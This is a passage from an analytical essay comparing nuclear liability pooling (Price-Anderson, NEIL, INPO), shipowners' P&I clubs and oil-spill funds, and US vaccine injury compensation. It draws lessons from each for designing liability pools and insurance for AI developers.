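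The Price-Anderson Act raises compensation but greatly reduces what the responsible company stands to lose. Suppose a company's only reactor does $40bn of damage, and the company has $5bn in other assets. Under ordinary law and without insurance, it would pay $5bn and go bankrupt. Under the Act, victims can receive $16.3bn, but the company pays only $166m of that, the same as the owner of any other reactor. Unlike the shared-excess pool discussed earlier, the Act doesn't make the responsible firm pay first, up to everything it has.

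### Whom victims can sue

US law achieves the effect of exclusive operator liability indirectly. Victims may still sue the manufacturer of a faulty valve, but the plant's insurance policy covers anyone who contributed to the accident, except the federal government. The operator's insurance and the industry's retrospective premiums therefore compensate victims no matter which covered party is at fault. Lawyers call this *economic channeling*. Japan's law goes further and bars claims against anyone but the operator.

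Insurers wanted all the cover for a nuclear accident in one policy. If every supplier bought its own policy, the same few insurers would have to pay several times for one accident, so they would offer less cover on each policy. With a single policy, they can commit as much cover as they are able to offer. But a supplier then has less reason to worry about its parts harming the public.

Japan has agreed to help finance new reactors in Tennessee and Alabama, but its lenders fear they might be liable for an accident despite this protection, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which reprints a Financial Times story. US officials had told the lenders they would not be liable, but had not put it in writing.

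Strict liability under the Act depends on how serious the accident is. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator and its insurers give up most of their defences, and a victim has to prove only that the release of radioactive material caused the harm. The NRC decided that Three Mile Island, the worst accident at a US nuclear power plant, did not qualify.

Proving the cause of an injury can be difficult even under strict liability, because cancer may appear decades after exposure. ANI has recently handled claims about exposures in the 1960s. Courts have also refused compensation for distress without physical injury.

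Ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, much as many insurers now exclude AI. Unlike people harmed by AI, victims of nuclear accidents have a dedicated source of money to replace the excluded cover.

In 2024 Congress extended the Act to December 31, 2065. The deadline applies to new reactors joining the system, and reactors already in it keep their protection for as long as they operate.

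### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, equipment failures and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor released very little radioactivity, and Arceneaux and colleagues report no detectable health effects on workers or the public.

Insurers opened a claims office within 24 hours after the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. They advanced money for living expenses and asked families to return what they didn't spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003.

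The insurers paid about $71m, roughly half of the $140m then available in the first layer. Of this, $42m went to claims and $29m to legal and other expenses. The Congressional Research Service (2018) cited a figure of $151m from the state insurance regulators' association, but its 2025 report uses the NRC's $71m.

Cleaning up the plant took about 12 years and cost $973m, almost 14 times what insurers paid on the public's claims. A nuclear operator that causes a serious accident can lose a plant worth billions, so it has a reason to take care even if a pool covers its liability. An AI developer might be able to correct a dangerous model and go on selling it, so an industry pool that removed most of its liability could leave it with much less to lose.

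### Fukushima

Japan had no industry pool when an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on March 11, 2011, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, faced strict and unlimited liability, but the law required it to have only about $1.1bn (at 2019 exchange rates) ready for compensation. Private insurers had excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state was responsible even for this first layer.

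| | Three Mile Island | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on liability | $560m | None |
| Money arranged beforehand for victims | $140m of insurance, then retrospective premiums and government cover | About $1.1bn |
| Damage to the public | $42m in claims paid | More than $90bn |
| Who paid | Insurers | TEPCO, with support from the state and other operators |

The Fukushima figure comes from media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate more than $200bn, but they include costs such as replacement power and reputational damage.

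TEPCO couldn't have paid the compensation alone. In May 2011 it accepted the government's terms for support, which included setting no upper limit on compensation, cutting its costs as far as possible and cooperating with an investigation of its management. The government set up a body to finance the payments and gave it bonds worth ¥5 trillion, about $60bn at the time. Other electricity companies with nuclear plants had to contribute too, although they had not caused the accident or agreed in advance to share its costs.

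Japan created a mutual fund after the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The fund gave victims a better source of money than TEPCO's assets, but it came too late to give the other operators a reason to inspect TEPCO's plants, because before 2011 they didn't expect to share the cost of an accident there. They now expect to share the cost of a future accident, which may give them a reason to monitor one another.

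Unlimited liability also didn't ensure that TEPCO was careful. In 2008 its engineers received an estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, but by 2011 the company had not built defences against one. This fits Shavell's argument that liability beyond a firm's assets doesn't deter it, though managers who thought the estimate implausible would have acted the same way.

It is unclear how the US cap would apply to a similar disaster. The Congressional Research Service calculates a limit of $47.8bn for releases from three reactors at one site, counting the $500m of insurance once and the second layer three times. That is about half of $90bn. If a court decided that the releases were one nuclear incident because one tsunami caused them, the limit would be $16.3bn, or 18%. An AI pool would face the same dispute over how many incidents to count if one flaw caused harm through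 several of a developer's models.

### The property mutual and the inspectors

Liability insurance pays for harm outside the plant. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also required operators to carry insurance for stabilizing and decontaminating the plant itself, because it feared they couldn't afford the work. The minimum is now $1.06bn per site. Only the operators' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), sells this cover.

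Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) promise to pay more if its losses are high. Its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, set a premium of $4.785m for the year and allowed NEIL to demand an additional amount of up to ten times the premium. In 2019 NEIL also reinsured 27.1% of the liability exposure of American Nuclear Insurers, so NEIL's members, the plant operators, collectively covered about $122m of each $450m liability policy they had bought from outside insurers.

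The industry inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which operators founded in 1979 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. Teams of INPO staff and experts from other companies review each plant about every two years. The plant's chief executive hears the results in person, and INPO gives the plant a numerical score. INPO's head told a government commission in 2010 that NEIL considers the score when it sets premiums, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. ANI's own engineers also inspect plants and send recommendations to the operators.

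NEIL also requires its members to join INPO, according to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. INPO has no legal power to make an operator join, but the NRC requires operators to carry insurance that only NEIL sells, so an operator would have difficulty leaving INPO. An AI pool could make inspection almost compulsory in the same way if the law required the cover and members couldn't easily buy it elsewhere.

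The premiums are probably too small to change owners' behavior much. A single-reactor site pays ANI about $1.1m a year on average. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, so the annual liability premium is little more than one day's revenue. If a poor INPO score doubled the South Texas property premium, the extra $4.8m would equal about five days' revenue from one such reactor. Owners have a far stronger financial reason to avoid an unplanned shutdown than to earn a discount.

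ANI adjusts its price for a reactor's operating record, but the reactor's size and location usually matter most, and the operator can't change those after building it. Part of the price depends on the whole industry's record. ANI puts about 75% of each liability premium in a reserve, and ten years later refunds what the industry's claims have not used up. In 2018 it returned just over $53m, or 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. A claim against one plant reduces every operator's refund, so operators share an interest in safety, but as in the earlier example of five developers, each gets little reward for its own safety.

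*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, examines why INPO nevertheless worked. The title comes from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". The executives feared that after another accident, the public would not distinguish good operators from bad ones and the government might close all their plants.

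Rees found that INPO relied heavily on embarrassment. At an annual meeting, its president showed the chief executives their plants' scores in front of their peers. In a case that Trout recounts from Rees's book, a utility's managers ignored repeated warnings, so INPO took the unusual step of sharing the warnings with the utility's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

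The utility was Philadelphia Electric, and the NRC had already closed its Peach Bottom plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO's intervention helped remove the managers, but its private warnings had failed for years. The case is a good example of peer review working alongside a regulator that can close a plant, but weak evidence that peer review would work without one.

### Did pooling make plants safer?

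US nuclear plants became more reliable. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) shows that they produced less than half of what they could have generated running continuously at full power in the early 1970s, and almost 91% by 2010. World Nuclear News reports that automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in the 1980s to none at a typical reactor, and that workers' routine radiation exposure fell to a sixth of its earlier level.

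Taylor and Wolak give INPO much of the credit, but shared liability probably didn't create the operators' motives for founding it, though it may have reinforced them. When they founded INPO in 1979, the most they could owe for another company's accident was $5m per reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns that in less than a week, though it would have taken longer at 1979 prices. The threat of the government closing every plant was far larger, and it would have existed without any insurance.

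INPO's effect is also hard to separate from the other changes after 1979. The NRC tightened its rules at the same time, and by 2012 it had about 4,000 employees and an annual budget of $1bn. After Fukushima it required further equipment and planning for floods and earthquakes. Three Mile Island would have frightened plant managers even if neither organisation had acted. Some of the improvement may also come from closures. The number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, and if the worst performers closed first, average performance would have risen without any change at the remaining plants.

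Changes in electricity markets provide a better test, because they affected some plants and not others. Regulators traditionally set the prices nuclear plants charged, which limited what an owner could gain by running a plant harder. Beginning in the late 1990s, regulated utilities sold about half of US reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. Taylor and Wolak worried that such changes could create new conflicts between profit and safety. In 2014 the economist Catherine Hausman compared the sold reactors, before and after their sale, with reactors that had not been sold. She found that after the sales, safety improved and the reactors generated more electricity.

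All the reactors in that comparison had the same liability pool, regulator and peer reviewers, so none of these can explain why the sold reactors improved more. Hausman's result shows that owners' incentives mattered within the pool, but not that pooling had no effect. The new owners kept the revenue from extra output, so they had more to gain from preventing breakdowns. Hausman's measures, such as unplanned shutdowns and fires, mostly capture problems that are bad for business anyway.

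*Insurance and the public–private management of risk* (Gudgel, 2023) reports a relationship between insurance premiums and measures of nuclear safety. Insurers charge less for plants with better records, so such a relationship would exist even if premiums had no influence on behaviour. The 1988 increase in retrospective premiums, from $5m to $63m per reactor, is a poor test of that influence because it applied to every large reactor at once and left no comparison group.

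The Department of Energy fully indemnifies the companies that run its nuclear facilities, up to $16.6bn, so they pay nothing for harm to the public. To keep them careful without that liability, Congress lets the department fine them for breaking safety rules, and employees and directors who do so knowingly and willfully can face criminal penalties. An AI pool that removed most of a developer's liability could use similar penalties, but someone would still have to detect the violations.

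### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics of Price-Anderson argue that it subsidizes nuclear power, because operators don't have to pay for or insure against damage above the cap. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at $60m per reactor per year before 1982, and about $22m after Congress raised the cap in 1988. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in the calculation, which reduced the $22m figure to about $2.3m. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor.

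The estimates for the system after 1988 therefore differ by a factor of about 37, before any adjustment for inflation. If an accident that does damage D has annual probability p, and the cap is C, the cap saves the operator an expected

p × max(D − C, 0)

each year, compared with a rule that made it pay for everything. Adding this up over all possible accidents gives the subsidy. The difficulty is that p is tiny and nobody knows it well.

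Arceneaux and colleagues list the most expensive accident in the operator's own risk study for each of five plants. At the Fermi plant in Michigan, that accident would cost $56.8bn outside the plant and has an estimated probability of 0.00072% a year. The 2020 liability cap of $13.4bn would leave $43.4bn uncovered, so the expected saving from the cap is about $310,000 a year. At Indian Point's second reactor, near New York City, the damage would be $42.2bn, but the estimated probability is only 0.000065% a year, so the expected saving is about $19,000 a year.

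Operating experience suggests a higher probability. The world's commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and have had two accidents at the highest level of the international severity scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or one per 10,000 reactor-years. At this rate the saving for a $56.8bn accident would be $4.3m per reactor per year, 14 times the figure based on Fermi's study. The rate may be too high for modern US plants, since Chernobyl had a very different design, but two accidents are too few to show by how much.

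Defenders reply that the Act gives victims a more reliable source of money than ordinary lawsuits would. Arceneaux and colleagues report that it has done this at negligible cost to the public, though ANI, which has an obvious interest in the system, supplied much of their report's discussion of insurance. The American Nuclear Society, a professional association, makes a similar argument. The argument about compensation is strong, because without the Act bankruptcy would limit what most operators could pay. The low cost so far is much less persuasive, because a promise to cover a rare disaster costs the government nothing until the disaster happens.

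The two sides disagree partly because they compare Price-Anderson with different alternatives. The cap is clearly a subsidy compared with making an operator pay for all the harm it causes. But if the operator would otherwise go bankrupt after paying $5bn, victims get more money under Price-Anderson, although the extra comes from other operators and the responsible company keeps most of its assets.

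Trout uses the second comparison to argue that a liability cap need not increase moral hazard, since a firm's assets already limit what it can pay. Trout would set the cap well above those assets and make insurance compulsory, and proposes a similar system for AI developers. As in Shavell's analysis of compulsory insurance, the system works only if the insurer can observe how careful each firm is.

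### What a record with few accidents can show

The United States has had no reactor meltdown since 1979. Its reactors have operated for roughly 4,500 reactor-years in that time, but even this is a small sample for judging a rare event. If each reactor has a chance r of a meltdown per year, the chance of seeing none in N reactor-years is approximately

e^(−rN)

This is 5% when rN equals 3. With N at 4,500, a risk as high as one in 1,500 per reactor-year would still have about a 5% chance of producing the observed record. At that risk, a fleet of 95 reactors would have a meltdown every 16 years on average. The record is good evidence against much higher risks, but we can't use it to tell moderately safe plants from extremely safe ones.

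The clean record since 1979 is even weaker evidence about the effect of pooling. If the risk without a pool is one meltdown per 10,000 reactor-years and pooling halves it, the chance of a clean record over that period is 64% without the pool and 80% with it. The record should therefore make us only slightly more confident that pooling works, because a clean record was the most likely outcome either way. Even if the pool had doubled the risk, the chance of a clean record would have been 41%.

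Researchers can use smaller problems, such as automatic shutdowns, because there are enough of them to compare. But these may have different causes from a disaster. Before 2011, Japanese reactors had some of the world's lowest rates of unplanned shutdowns, but those rates gave no indication of whether Fukushima's sea defences were high enough. An AI pool might likewise collect plenty of data on minor errors and learn little about the failures that could bankrupt it.

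Small cases also dominate the record of payments. From 1957 to 2018, ANI and its predecessors paid about $522m in losses and expenses over 243 alleged incidents. Three Mile Island accounted for only 14% of that total, and most of the other claims under the Act concerned workers' exposure or normal releases from plants. No accident has exceeded the first layer, so operators have never had to pay retrospective premiums for another company's accident. Nobody knows how many would pay on time, or whether Congress would hold them to the full amount if an accident had just forced them to close their own reactors.

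## Shipowners' mutuals and oil-spill funds

Unlike US nuclear operators, shipowners regularly pay for each other's accidents. They do so through *protection and indemnity clubs* (P&I clubs), mutuals that cover an owner's liability to others, such as injured crew or towns with oil on their beaches. When a tanker spills oil, the companies that receive oil by sea may also have to pay. AI developers and deployers could divide a loss in a similar way.

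After a British law exposed shipowners to liabilities that ordinary marine insurers didn't want to cover, shipowners formed the first club to share those liabilities among its members in 1855. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes mutual risk pools for AI based on this model.

### How the clubs share a loss

The twelve clubs in the International Group cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, according to the American Club, a member. The club whose member caused the harm pays the first $10m of a claim, and all twelve share the next $90m. The group jointly buys reinsurance for claims above $100m. The table uses the 2026/27 limits from UK P&I Club's *Circular 22/25* (2025).

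| Who pays | Part of the claim | $60m claim | $4bn claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own club | First $10m | $10m | $10m |
| All twelve clubs | Next $90m | $50m | $90m |
| Reinsurers, main contract | Next $2.25bn | 0 | $2.25bn |
| Reinsurers, additional cover | Next $1bn | 0 | $1bn |
| Levy on shipowners | Above $3.35bn | 0 | $650m |

Oil pollution is an exception, because the clubs cover it only up to $1bn.

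The levy in the last row is an *overspill call*, a retrospective premium with a separate cap for each ship. A 1976 treaty limits the owner's liability for property damage, and the cap is 2.5% of that limit. If the limit is $20m, the owner owes at most $500,000 for that ship. Skuld (2025), another club, estimates that these calls raise total cover to about $8bn. The clubs have never needed an overspill call. The Shipowners' Club expected the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012, to cost about $1.5bn, which the reinsurance could absorb.

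The clubs fund some of this reinsurance themselves through Hydra, a captive insurer they jointly own. Hydra covers part of the shared layer above $30m. In the lowest layer of the main contract, it also bears the first $103.6m a year of losses that would otherwise go to open-market reinsurers.

For most kinds of claim, the reinsurers restore their full cover after each loss, however many there are in a year. But above $750m, they pay at most $1.6bn a year for all losses from malicious cyberattacks, and the clubs share any shortfall. The limit is presumably due to accumulation risk, since one piece of malicious code could disable hundreds of ships. An AI pool would probably have to accept a similar annual limit.

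### How the clubs keep shipowners careful

Afroze argues that mutual clubs avoid moral hazard because all members pay when one has a big loss. But sharing losses gives each owner little reward for its own care, as in the earlier example of five developers, so the clubs also use measures aimed at individual owners.

Each owner pays a deductible, and a bad claims record can raise the owner's premium. Skuld raised premiums by at least 10% across the board in 2022/23, then switched to individual adjustments the following year. For example, if an owner with a $500,000 annual premium and a $50,000 deductible causes a $5m claim, and the club raises the premium by 15% for five years, the owner pays $375,000 in extra premiums plus the deductible, a total of 8.5% of the loss.

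The clubs also inspect ships and require members to meet safety standards and train their crews. A club can refuse to cover an owner who doesn't comply. Refusal can be a stronger threat than a higher premium, because the law requires tanker owners to have liability insurance.

A club that admits careless owners could pass much of the cost to the other eleven clubs. To discourage this, the group divides the part of a claim between $10m and $50m according to each club's claims record as well as its tonnage and premiums. Between $50m and $100m, the club that brought the claim pays 7.5%, and all the clubs share the rest by tonnage.

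If a club with 10% of the tonnage brings a $90m claim, it keeps $3m of the $40m above $50m and pays a tenth of the other $37m, for a total of $6.7m in this layer. With simple sharing by tonnage, it would pay $4m. Each extra dollar of loss in the layer costs the club about 17 cents instead of 10. The clubs were already using this method in 2015/16, when the claiming club kept 10% of one layer and 5% of the next, according to London P&I.

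The group charges owners for reinsurance by type of ship. For 2026/27, it raised the rate for container ships by 15% and cut the rate for tankers carrying persistent oil (heavier oil that is slow to disperse) by 8%, reflecting recent claims. The owner of a 100,000-gross-ton container ship now pays about $102,000 a year, about $13,000 more than before, even if the ship has never had an accident. The reinsurance charge covers rare, very large losses, which are hard to predict from a single ship's record.

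### Why oil companies also pay

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off England and spilled 119,000 tonnes of oil, according to *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* by ITOPF, a non-profit that advises on responding to spills. Governments then negotiated a treaty on compensation but disagreed about whether the shipowner or the cargo owner should bear the cost. The shipowner controls the ship but could buy only limited insurance. The cargo makes such an accident so damaging, and oil companies profit from transporting it.

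The governments compromised. A 1969 treaty made the shipowner liable up to a limit, and a 1971 treaty created a fund, paid for by companies that receive oil, to cover damage above that limit. The fund began work in 1978.

Under the current version, the shipowner is strictly liable up to a limit that depends on the ship's tonnage, and must carry insurance, according to the *1992 Fund Financial Review 2023* (2024) from the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds). These two intergovernmental funds provide the next layers. The 1992 Fund brings the total compensation available to 203m *special drawing rights* (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit based on several major currencies. In countries that have also joined the Supplementary Fund, the total rises to 750m SDR, or about $1bn. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 123 members of the 1992 Fund and 34 of the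 Supplementary Fund.

Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay into both funds in proportion to the amount they receive. The 1992 Fund collects money for large spills after they happen. The *Princess Empress* sank off the Philippines in February 2023, and in 2025 the Fund called for another £5m for the spill's victims, due by March 2026 (IOPC Funds, 2025). By then it had paid more than 34,000 claims.

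A company that hires well-maintained tankers pays the same levy per tonne as one that hires poorly maintained ones. The levy therefore gives companies almost no reason to choose safer ships. The first treaty also bars victims from suing the company that hired the tanker, except in extreme cases such as deliberate harm.

This weakness would matter more for AI. A company waiting for oil has little control over the tanker once it is at sea, but a deployer decides what an AI agent may do and how closely to supervise it. A levy based only on how much AI a deployer uses would not reflect these choices.

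### How shipowners took back some of the cost

The Supplementary Fund made much more money available for victims, but oil receivers provided all of it. Shipowners offered to share the overall cost of claims equally with them, according to Steamship Mutual's *STOPIA 2006 and TOPIA* (2006), and two binding agreements followed in February 2006. Governments had been considering changes to the treaties, so shipowners may have hoped the offer would prevent higher limits on their liability.

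Under STOPIA, the owner of a small tanker repays the 1992 Fund for compensation above the owner's legal limit, until the owner has paid 20m SDR in total. Under TOPIA, the owner repays the Supplementary Fund half of what it spends. The table applies these rules to three hypothetical spills in a country that belongs to both funds. The small tanker has a legal limit of 4.5m SDR, and the large one 80m SDR.

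| Spill (amounts in SDR) | Owner, treaties alone | Oil receivers, treaties alone | Owner, with agreements | Oil receivers, with agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tanker, 12m | 4.5m | 7.5m | 12m | 0 |
| Small tanker, 30m | 4.5m | 25.5m | 20m | 10m |
| Large tanker, 500m | 80m | 420m | 228.5m | 271.5m |

Victims receive the same amount whether the 1992 Fund or the shipowner's mutual insurer, known as a club, ultimately bears the cost. In 2016 the *Trident Star*, a small tanker, spilled fuel oil at a Malaysian port. The Fund began paying claimants and the owner's club reimbursed it, according to Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds*.

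The two industries also agreed to review their shares of the total cost every ten years and to correct the imbalance if either has borne more than 60%. The next review was due in 2026, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*. AI developers and deployers could adopt a similar rule, since nobody can yet predict which of them would pay more under a given set of limits. However, reviewing total costs doesn't show which firms were careless.

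### The Prestige

On November 13, 2002, the tanker *Prestige* got into trouble off north-west Spain. It later broke in two and sank, spilling about 63,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. The oil reached Spain, France and Portugal.

The owner's legal liability limit was €22.8m, and the 1992 Fund could bring total compensation to €171.5m. The Supplementary Fund did not exist yet. By September 2005, claims had reached €829m in Spain, €97m in France and €4.3m in Portugal, according to IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2005).

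| | Amount | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's layer | €22.8m | 2% |
| 1992 Fund's layer | €148.7m | 16% |
| Claims beyond both layers | €758.8m | 82% |
| Total claimed by September 2005 | €930.3m | 100% |

Some of these claims may have been excessive, but the Fund's early estimate put valid damage in Spain alone at no less than €303m, far more than the money available. If the Fund had paid the first claimants in full, it would have had nothing left for the rest. It paid Spain €16m at first, then another €41.5m against a bank guarantee that covered the risk of overpayment. IOPC Funds (2022) put the final level of payment at 15.22% of each valid loss.

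According to Consorseguros, the Spanish government also let victims claim compensation from its finance ministry instead of the IOPC Funds, and a state insurance body appraised losses for the ministry.

In January 2016 the Spanish Supreme Court ruled that the owner could not rely on the legal limit, and that its insurer, the London P&I Club, was liable up to $1bn. The treaty removes the limit for an owner who causes damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing it will probably result. The club fought the claim in the English courts for years. Victims also had to wait for the undisputed money, which a Spanish court distributed in November 2019, 17 years after the spill.

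The 1992 Fund has tried to recover some of its costs from the American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the *Prestige* as seaworthy. It sued in France in 2012, but in February 2025 a court in Bordeaux ruled that the claim was too late. The Fund and the French government have appealed.

Governments agreed in 2003 to create the Supplementary Fund. Its 750m SDR limit would have been about €953m at the exchange rate used for the *Prestige*, slightly more than the total claimed by September 2005.

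### When the first layer fails

The 1992 Fund also pays when an owner and its insurer can't meet their share. In 2012 the *Alfa I* sank near Piraeus, and the Fund paid the main clean-up contractor €12m. It has tried to recover €5.26m of this from the owner's insurer, which lost its licence in 2018. By November 2025, the Fund had found buyers for two of the insurer's buildings, for a combined €575,000. After a smaller tanker, the *Nesa R3*, sank off Oman in 2013, the owner and insurer refused to pay, and the Fund expects to recover little or nothing.

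This protects victims but can also weaken shipowners' incentive to carry sound insurance. An owner who buys cheap cover from an unreliable insurer leaves oil receivers to pay if there is a spill. An AI fund above a layer of compulsory insurance would have the same problem unless somebody checked the insurers.

That is difficult even for governments. When the container ship *Amnah* sank at a Turkish port in December 2024, it had a certificate based on a policy that the harbour authorities had verified on the insurer's website. The insurer then denied the policy was valid and paid nothing.

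The danger has grown with the *shadow fleet*, ships that carry sanctioned oil, often without reliable insurance. Comité Maritime International gives an estimate of 600 to 1,100 such ships. An official told Insurance Day that the Funds would probably have to pay for a spill from one of them, unless hostilities caused it (*Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill*).

The IOPC Funds applied that exception in 2026, when they said they would not pay to clean up a spill from the *Caroline Bezengi*, a sanctioned tanker with no recognised Western insurer. The ship was carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian oil when it got into difficulty off Yemen in June after an apparent blast. It ran aground off Oman three weeks later, and by August the slick covered more than 2,000 square kilometres, according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline*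 (2026). The Funds said they were treating the incident as an act of war, although nobody had claimed responsibility for an attack.

An act of war exempts both the owner and the 1992 Fund, so it can remove every layer of compensation. The Fund must prove that war or hostilities caused the damage, but Oman couldn't wait for a court to decide before dealing with the oil. In December, Omani officials were still discussing how to unload the ship, according to *NCEM holds a meeting to discuss cases of environmental pollution* (Times of Oman, 2026). An AI scheme with a similar exclusion might pay nothing after a cyberattack by a hostile state, even if the developer's poor security had made the attack possible.

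### Did these schemes reduce spills?

Tanker spills of more than 7 tonnes have fallen by over 90% since the 1970s, although ITOPF reports little change in the last decade.

| Period | Spills over 7 tonnes | Average per year | Oil spilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 358 | 36 | 1,134,000 tonnes |
| 2000s | 181 | 18 | 196,000 tonnes |
| 2010s | 63 | 6 | 164,000 tonnes |
| 2020–2025 | 43 | 7 | 42,000 tonnes |

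The number of spills is a better guide than the amount of oil, because a single accident can account for most of the oil spilled in a decade. The *Sanchi*, which collided with a freighter off China in 2018, accounts for about 70% of the oil spilled in the 2010s. ITOPF's figures exclude spills caused by acts of war, so the *Caroline Bezengi* may never appear in them.

Shipments of oil by sea grew overall, so less trade alone does not explain the decline. Safety rules changed a great deal over the same period, and Seatrade Maritime links the sharp fall in the 1980s to new rules on safety and pollution. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in 1989, the United States and then the International Maritime Organization (the UN's shipping regulator) began to require double hulls. A double hull has a space between the outer hull and the cargo tanks, so a minor collision or grounding can damage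 the ship without releasing oil. Governments sped up the removal of single-hull tankers after the *Prestige* sank.

Double hulls became common while the number of spills was falling fastest, from 358 in the 1990s to 63 in the 2010s. In the same period, the 1992 treaties took effect in 1996 and governments raised the liability limits in 2003, so timing alone can't separate the effects of safer ships from those of the compensation system. Afroze credits the clubs' standards for inspection and crew training with substantial improvements in safety. Those standards may well have helped, but we can't tell from the spill totals by how much.

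Comparing countries wouldn't settle the question either. The United States has its own liability system and doesn't belong to the IOPC Funds, but many of the same tankers, covered by the same clubs, call at its ports and at those of member countries. If an owner makes a tanker safer for voyages to one country, it is also safer on voyages to the others.

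## Vaccine injury compensation

US vaccine makers have no retention for most of the injuries their products cause. They pay a tax on each dose into a federal fund that compensates injured people, and they can pass the tax on in the price. A maker's tax rate doesn't depend on how many injuries its vaccine causes. If removing liability makes companies careless, the effect should be visible among vaccine makers.

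### Why Congress created the fund

In the early 1980s, the usual pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine contained whole killed bacteria. It often caused fevers and sometimes seizures, and many parents believed it also caused lasting brain damage. Television programmes spread the fear, and a surge of lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market and led the rest to raise prices, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) by KFF, a US health research organisation. Two of the three US makers of DTP, the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, stopped producing it. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

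The lawsuits didn't work well for families either. Most claimants lost, according to *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, a CIDRAP commentary by law professor Dorit Reiss. Claimants had to prove both that the vaccine caused the harm and that someone was at fault.

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP) through the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. The program offers claimants an easier route to compensation and limits the liability of manufacturers and vaccinators. Congress had a particular reason to protect this industry, because a vaccinated child is less likely to infect other people, who pay the manufacturer nothing. A company that bears the full cost of side effects but collects only part of the benefit will make too few vaccines.

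### Following a claim

Suppose a man develops Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, two weeks after a flu vaccination. He has three years from his first symptoms to file a petition in the US Court of Federal Claims against the health secretary, not the manufacturer. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which runs the programme, reviews his medical records, and the Justice Department then states the government's position.

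He doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. He may not have to prove that the vaccine made him ill either, because the *Vaccine Injury Table* lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which symptoms must begin. For Guillain-Barré after a flu vaccination, that period is 3 to 42 days. His illness began within that period, so the law presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause.

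If his symptoms had begun on day 50, he would have had to prove causation himself. That requires a medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and a plausible interval between vaccination and illness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026).

A *special master*, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides whether a claimant qualifies and how much to award. The award covers medical costs and lost earnings, plus up to $250,000 for pain and suffering. If a claimant's medical costs and lost earnings come to $900,000 and the special master values the pain and suffering at $400,000, the award is $1.15m. If the vaccine caused a death, the estate receives $250,000. Congress set both limits in 1986 and has never raised them, although consumer prices have roughly tripled since then.

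The fund pays the man's lawyer separately, and the lawyer may not charge him anything more. It can also pay lawyers who lose, if they brought the claim in good faith and had a reasonable basis for it. If the man accepts the award, he can't sue the manufacturer or the person who vaccinated him. He can reject the award and sue, or withdraw his petition and sue if the special master hasn't decided within 240 days.

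A programme that presumes causation will pay for some illnesses the vaccine didn't cause. About 1 or 2 people in 100,000 develop Guillain-Barré each year with or without vaccination, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) puts the extra risk from flu vaccine at about 1 or 2 cases per million doses. At the midpoints of these ranges, a million doses would cause 1.5 cases, and another 15 × 40/365 = 1.6 people would fall ill by chance within the table's 40 days. The programme would pay everyone who claimed, so about half the money would go to people the vaccine hadn't harmed. But the people it did harm wouldn't have to prove causation, which a doctor often can't determine from a single case. The government can judge whether this trade-off is worthwhile only because researchers have estimated both rates.

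### Speed and cost

By August 1, 2026, people had filed about 30,100 petitions, according to HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). The programme had compensated 13,310 and dismissed 13,360. It had spent about $5.7bn, including lawyers' fees.

The programme compensated 80% of the petitions it decided in the fiscal year ending September 2025, far more than the even split in the older total. That total includes thousands of claims that vaccines had caused autism, which the programme dismissed after finding no credible evidence for them.

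Among compensated petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, 59% ended in settlements, 36% in government concessions, and 5% in rulings for the claimant by special masters or judges. A settlement doesn't establish that the vaccine caused the injury, so the number of awards is a poor measure of how much harm vaccines do. HRSA says that about one person is compensated per million doses, but its own figures (11,050 people and 5.65 billion doses) give almost two.

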